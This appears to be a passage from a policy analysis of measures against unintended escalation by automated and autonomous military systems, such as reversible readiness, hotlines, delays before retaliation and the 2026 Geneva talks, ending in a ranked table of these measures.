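No two states have agreed to wait before their automated systems retaliate. The nearest proposal, in Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), is for a formal commitment to human control and talks on automated "firebreaks", points at which escalation would have to stop. Waiting makes most sense for counterattacks and least for defences. In an invented example, a program might name the right source of a cyberattack 70 per cent of the time within a minute and 95 per cent of the time after a day. Over 20 counterattacks, waiting a day would cut the number that hit the wrong country from six to one, on average. The defender could still block the intrusion at once, so it would lose little by waiting to retaliate.

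Pausing is harder when the retaliating force might not survive the delay. Governments have dealt with this by changing the forces themselves rather than signing promises about software. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, and Soviet bombers followed within days. Crews would have needed hours to reload weapons, and each side could see the other's aircraft from space. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other, but this gave neither side more time to decide, because each could reverse the change in minutes and neither could check whether the other had.

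Rules for raising readiness in reversible steps apply the same idea in a crisis. Phua wants governments to distinguish internal alerts and reversible steps from visible troop movements, public signals and promises to allies. A government could let commanders order internal alerts and reversible steps after a warning, but leave the other decisions to political leaders. Russian ministers in 1914 lacked a tested step between secret preparation and general mobilization. Russia's partial alert during the Balkan crisis of 1912–13 had been slow and expensive, but it had not led to war.

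Automatic trading halts on stock exchanges are one model for a military pause. Since the 1987 crash, American exchanges have temporarily stopped all trading when prices fall far enough in a day, and the five-second halt in 2010 let buyers return to the market. These halts work because one exchange can stop every trader at the same moment. Two armed forces in a crisis have no such authority above them, so each would have to trust the other to stop.

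People may also act faster if they expect a pause. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped trading for fifteen minutes after a 5 per cent fall in share prices and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors rushed to sell before the market closed. The rule shut the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended it. A military pause triggered by a known level of fighting could have the same effect, because a commander who expects a freeze has reason to seize ground before it starts.

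### The Geneva talks

On 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments did not commit to binding rules, which Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted that year. The talks work by consensus, so any of the 128 countries in the underlying weapons convention can block a text. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

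The talks are better timed than any pause in 1914, because armed forces have not yet fielded such weapons widely. Nothing else about them can be tested, because no rule exists. If the accord dealt only with protecting civilians, it would do little for crisis stability, because two armies could obey it perfectly and still react to each other too fast. A clause on what weapons do when they lose contact with their commanders would matter more in a crisis.

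### What critics say about pauses

Pauses may favour the aggressor, who can use the time to prepare, as Soviet crews did in 1962. Joffre thought France would lose miles of territory for each day it delayed. Kennedy responded to this problem by delaying only the attack, while reconnaissance flights and preparations for an invasion continued. A government can also learn about its rival by proposing a pause that would put neither side at much of a military disadvantage. Suppose it thinks the rival is equally likely to want war or a settlement, and that nine in ten rivals who want a settlement would accept such a pause, as would three in ten who want war and would use it as cover. If the rival refuses, the chance that it wants war rises from 50 to about 88 per cent. If it accepts, the chance falls to 25 per cent. But if waiting is so dangerous that only four in ten rivals who want a settlement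 would accept, while three in ten who want war still would, a refusal raises the chance to only about 54 per cent. Jervis thinks intransigence can be a sensible bargaining tactic, which is another reason to interpret a refusal cautiously.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, concede that a ban on automated nuclear launch would be hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. States will not share the source code, and some may bluff about having such a system because the threat is useful. They still favour a binding agreement, written into each country's own law, because breaking a public promise carries greater consequences. They also favour forces that can survive a first strike and threats of sanctions against states caught building such systems. This only partly answers the verification problem, because it increases the consequences of cheating without helping to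 detect it. Measures that other states can see in aircraft and ships, like those of 1991, avoid the problem, and governments can test a hotline every day.

A checkpoint can also become a rubber stamp, and automation bias makes this more likely when people are short of time. Even a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons can get less scrutiny than it seems to. In Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Bruce Blair describes emergency conferences, some after real missile launches, in which notice often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none joined, and the president would have been alone with the general who briefs him on his options. The best remedy is to give the person at the checkpoint time, separate evidence and the authority to refuse. Petrov had a second sensor to check in 1983. Kennedy had advisers who disagreed with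 one another, and he refused a strike they had already approved in principle.

### Ranking the measures

The order below follows the historical evidence and takes no account of how easily governments could agree on each measure.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules for reversible readiness | The 1962 quarantine; the bombers of 1991 | Rivals may misread even limited steps |
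| 2 | Human decision over nuclear use | Kennedy's refusal to retaliate; the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 | Governs only the last step |
| 3 | Leader and military hotlines | The carrier aircraft of 1967; the ceasefire of 2025 | Useless if nobody answers or the speaker lacks authority |
| 4 | Agreed delays before automated retaliation | Mistaken suspicions that cleared up with time | No state has tried one |
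| 5 | Directive 3000.09 | The harm done by unreviewed plans in 1914 | Reviews weapons, not plans, and leaves out cyber |
| 6 | Automatic halts on the trading model | The five-second halt of 2010 | No authority over both sides; may cause a rush |
| 7 | The Geneva talks | None yet | No agreed rule |

Readiness rules take priority over human control because 1914 had human checkpoints at every stage. Two emperors, a tsar and several cabinets had to approve mobilization, and all of them eventually did. Human approval is a good defence against false alarms caused by a faulty chip or a cloud that looks like a missile, but a much weaker one when a general warns, perhaps correctly, that waiting until tomorrow will lose the war. Reversible measures reduce how often leaders face that warning.

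Hotlines, in third place, rank well above agreed delays, in fourth, because hotlines have a track record in real crises and agreed delays are supported only by argument. The order of the last three is less certain. A revised directive that covered decision support and required planners to keep smaller options ready would rank near the top, but a weaker one might fall below the trading halts.
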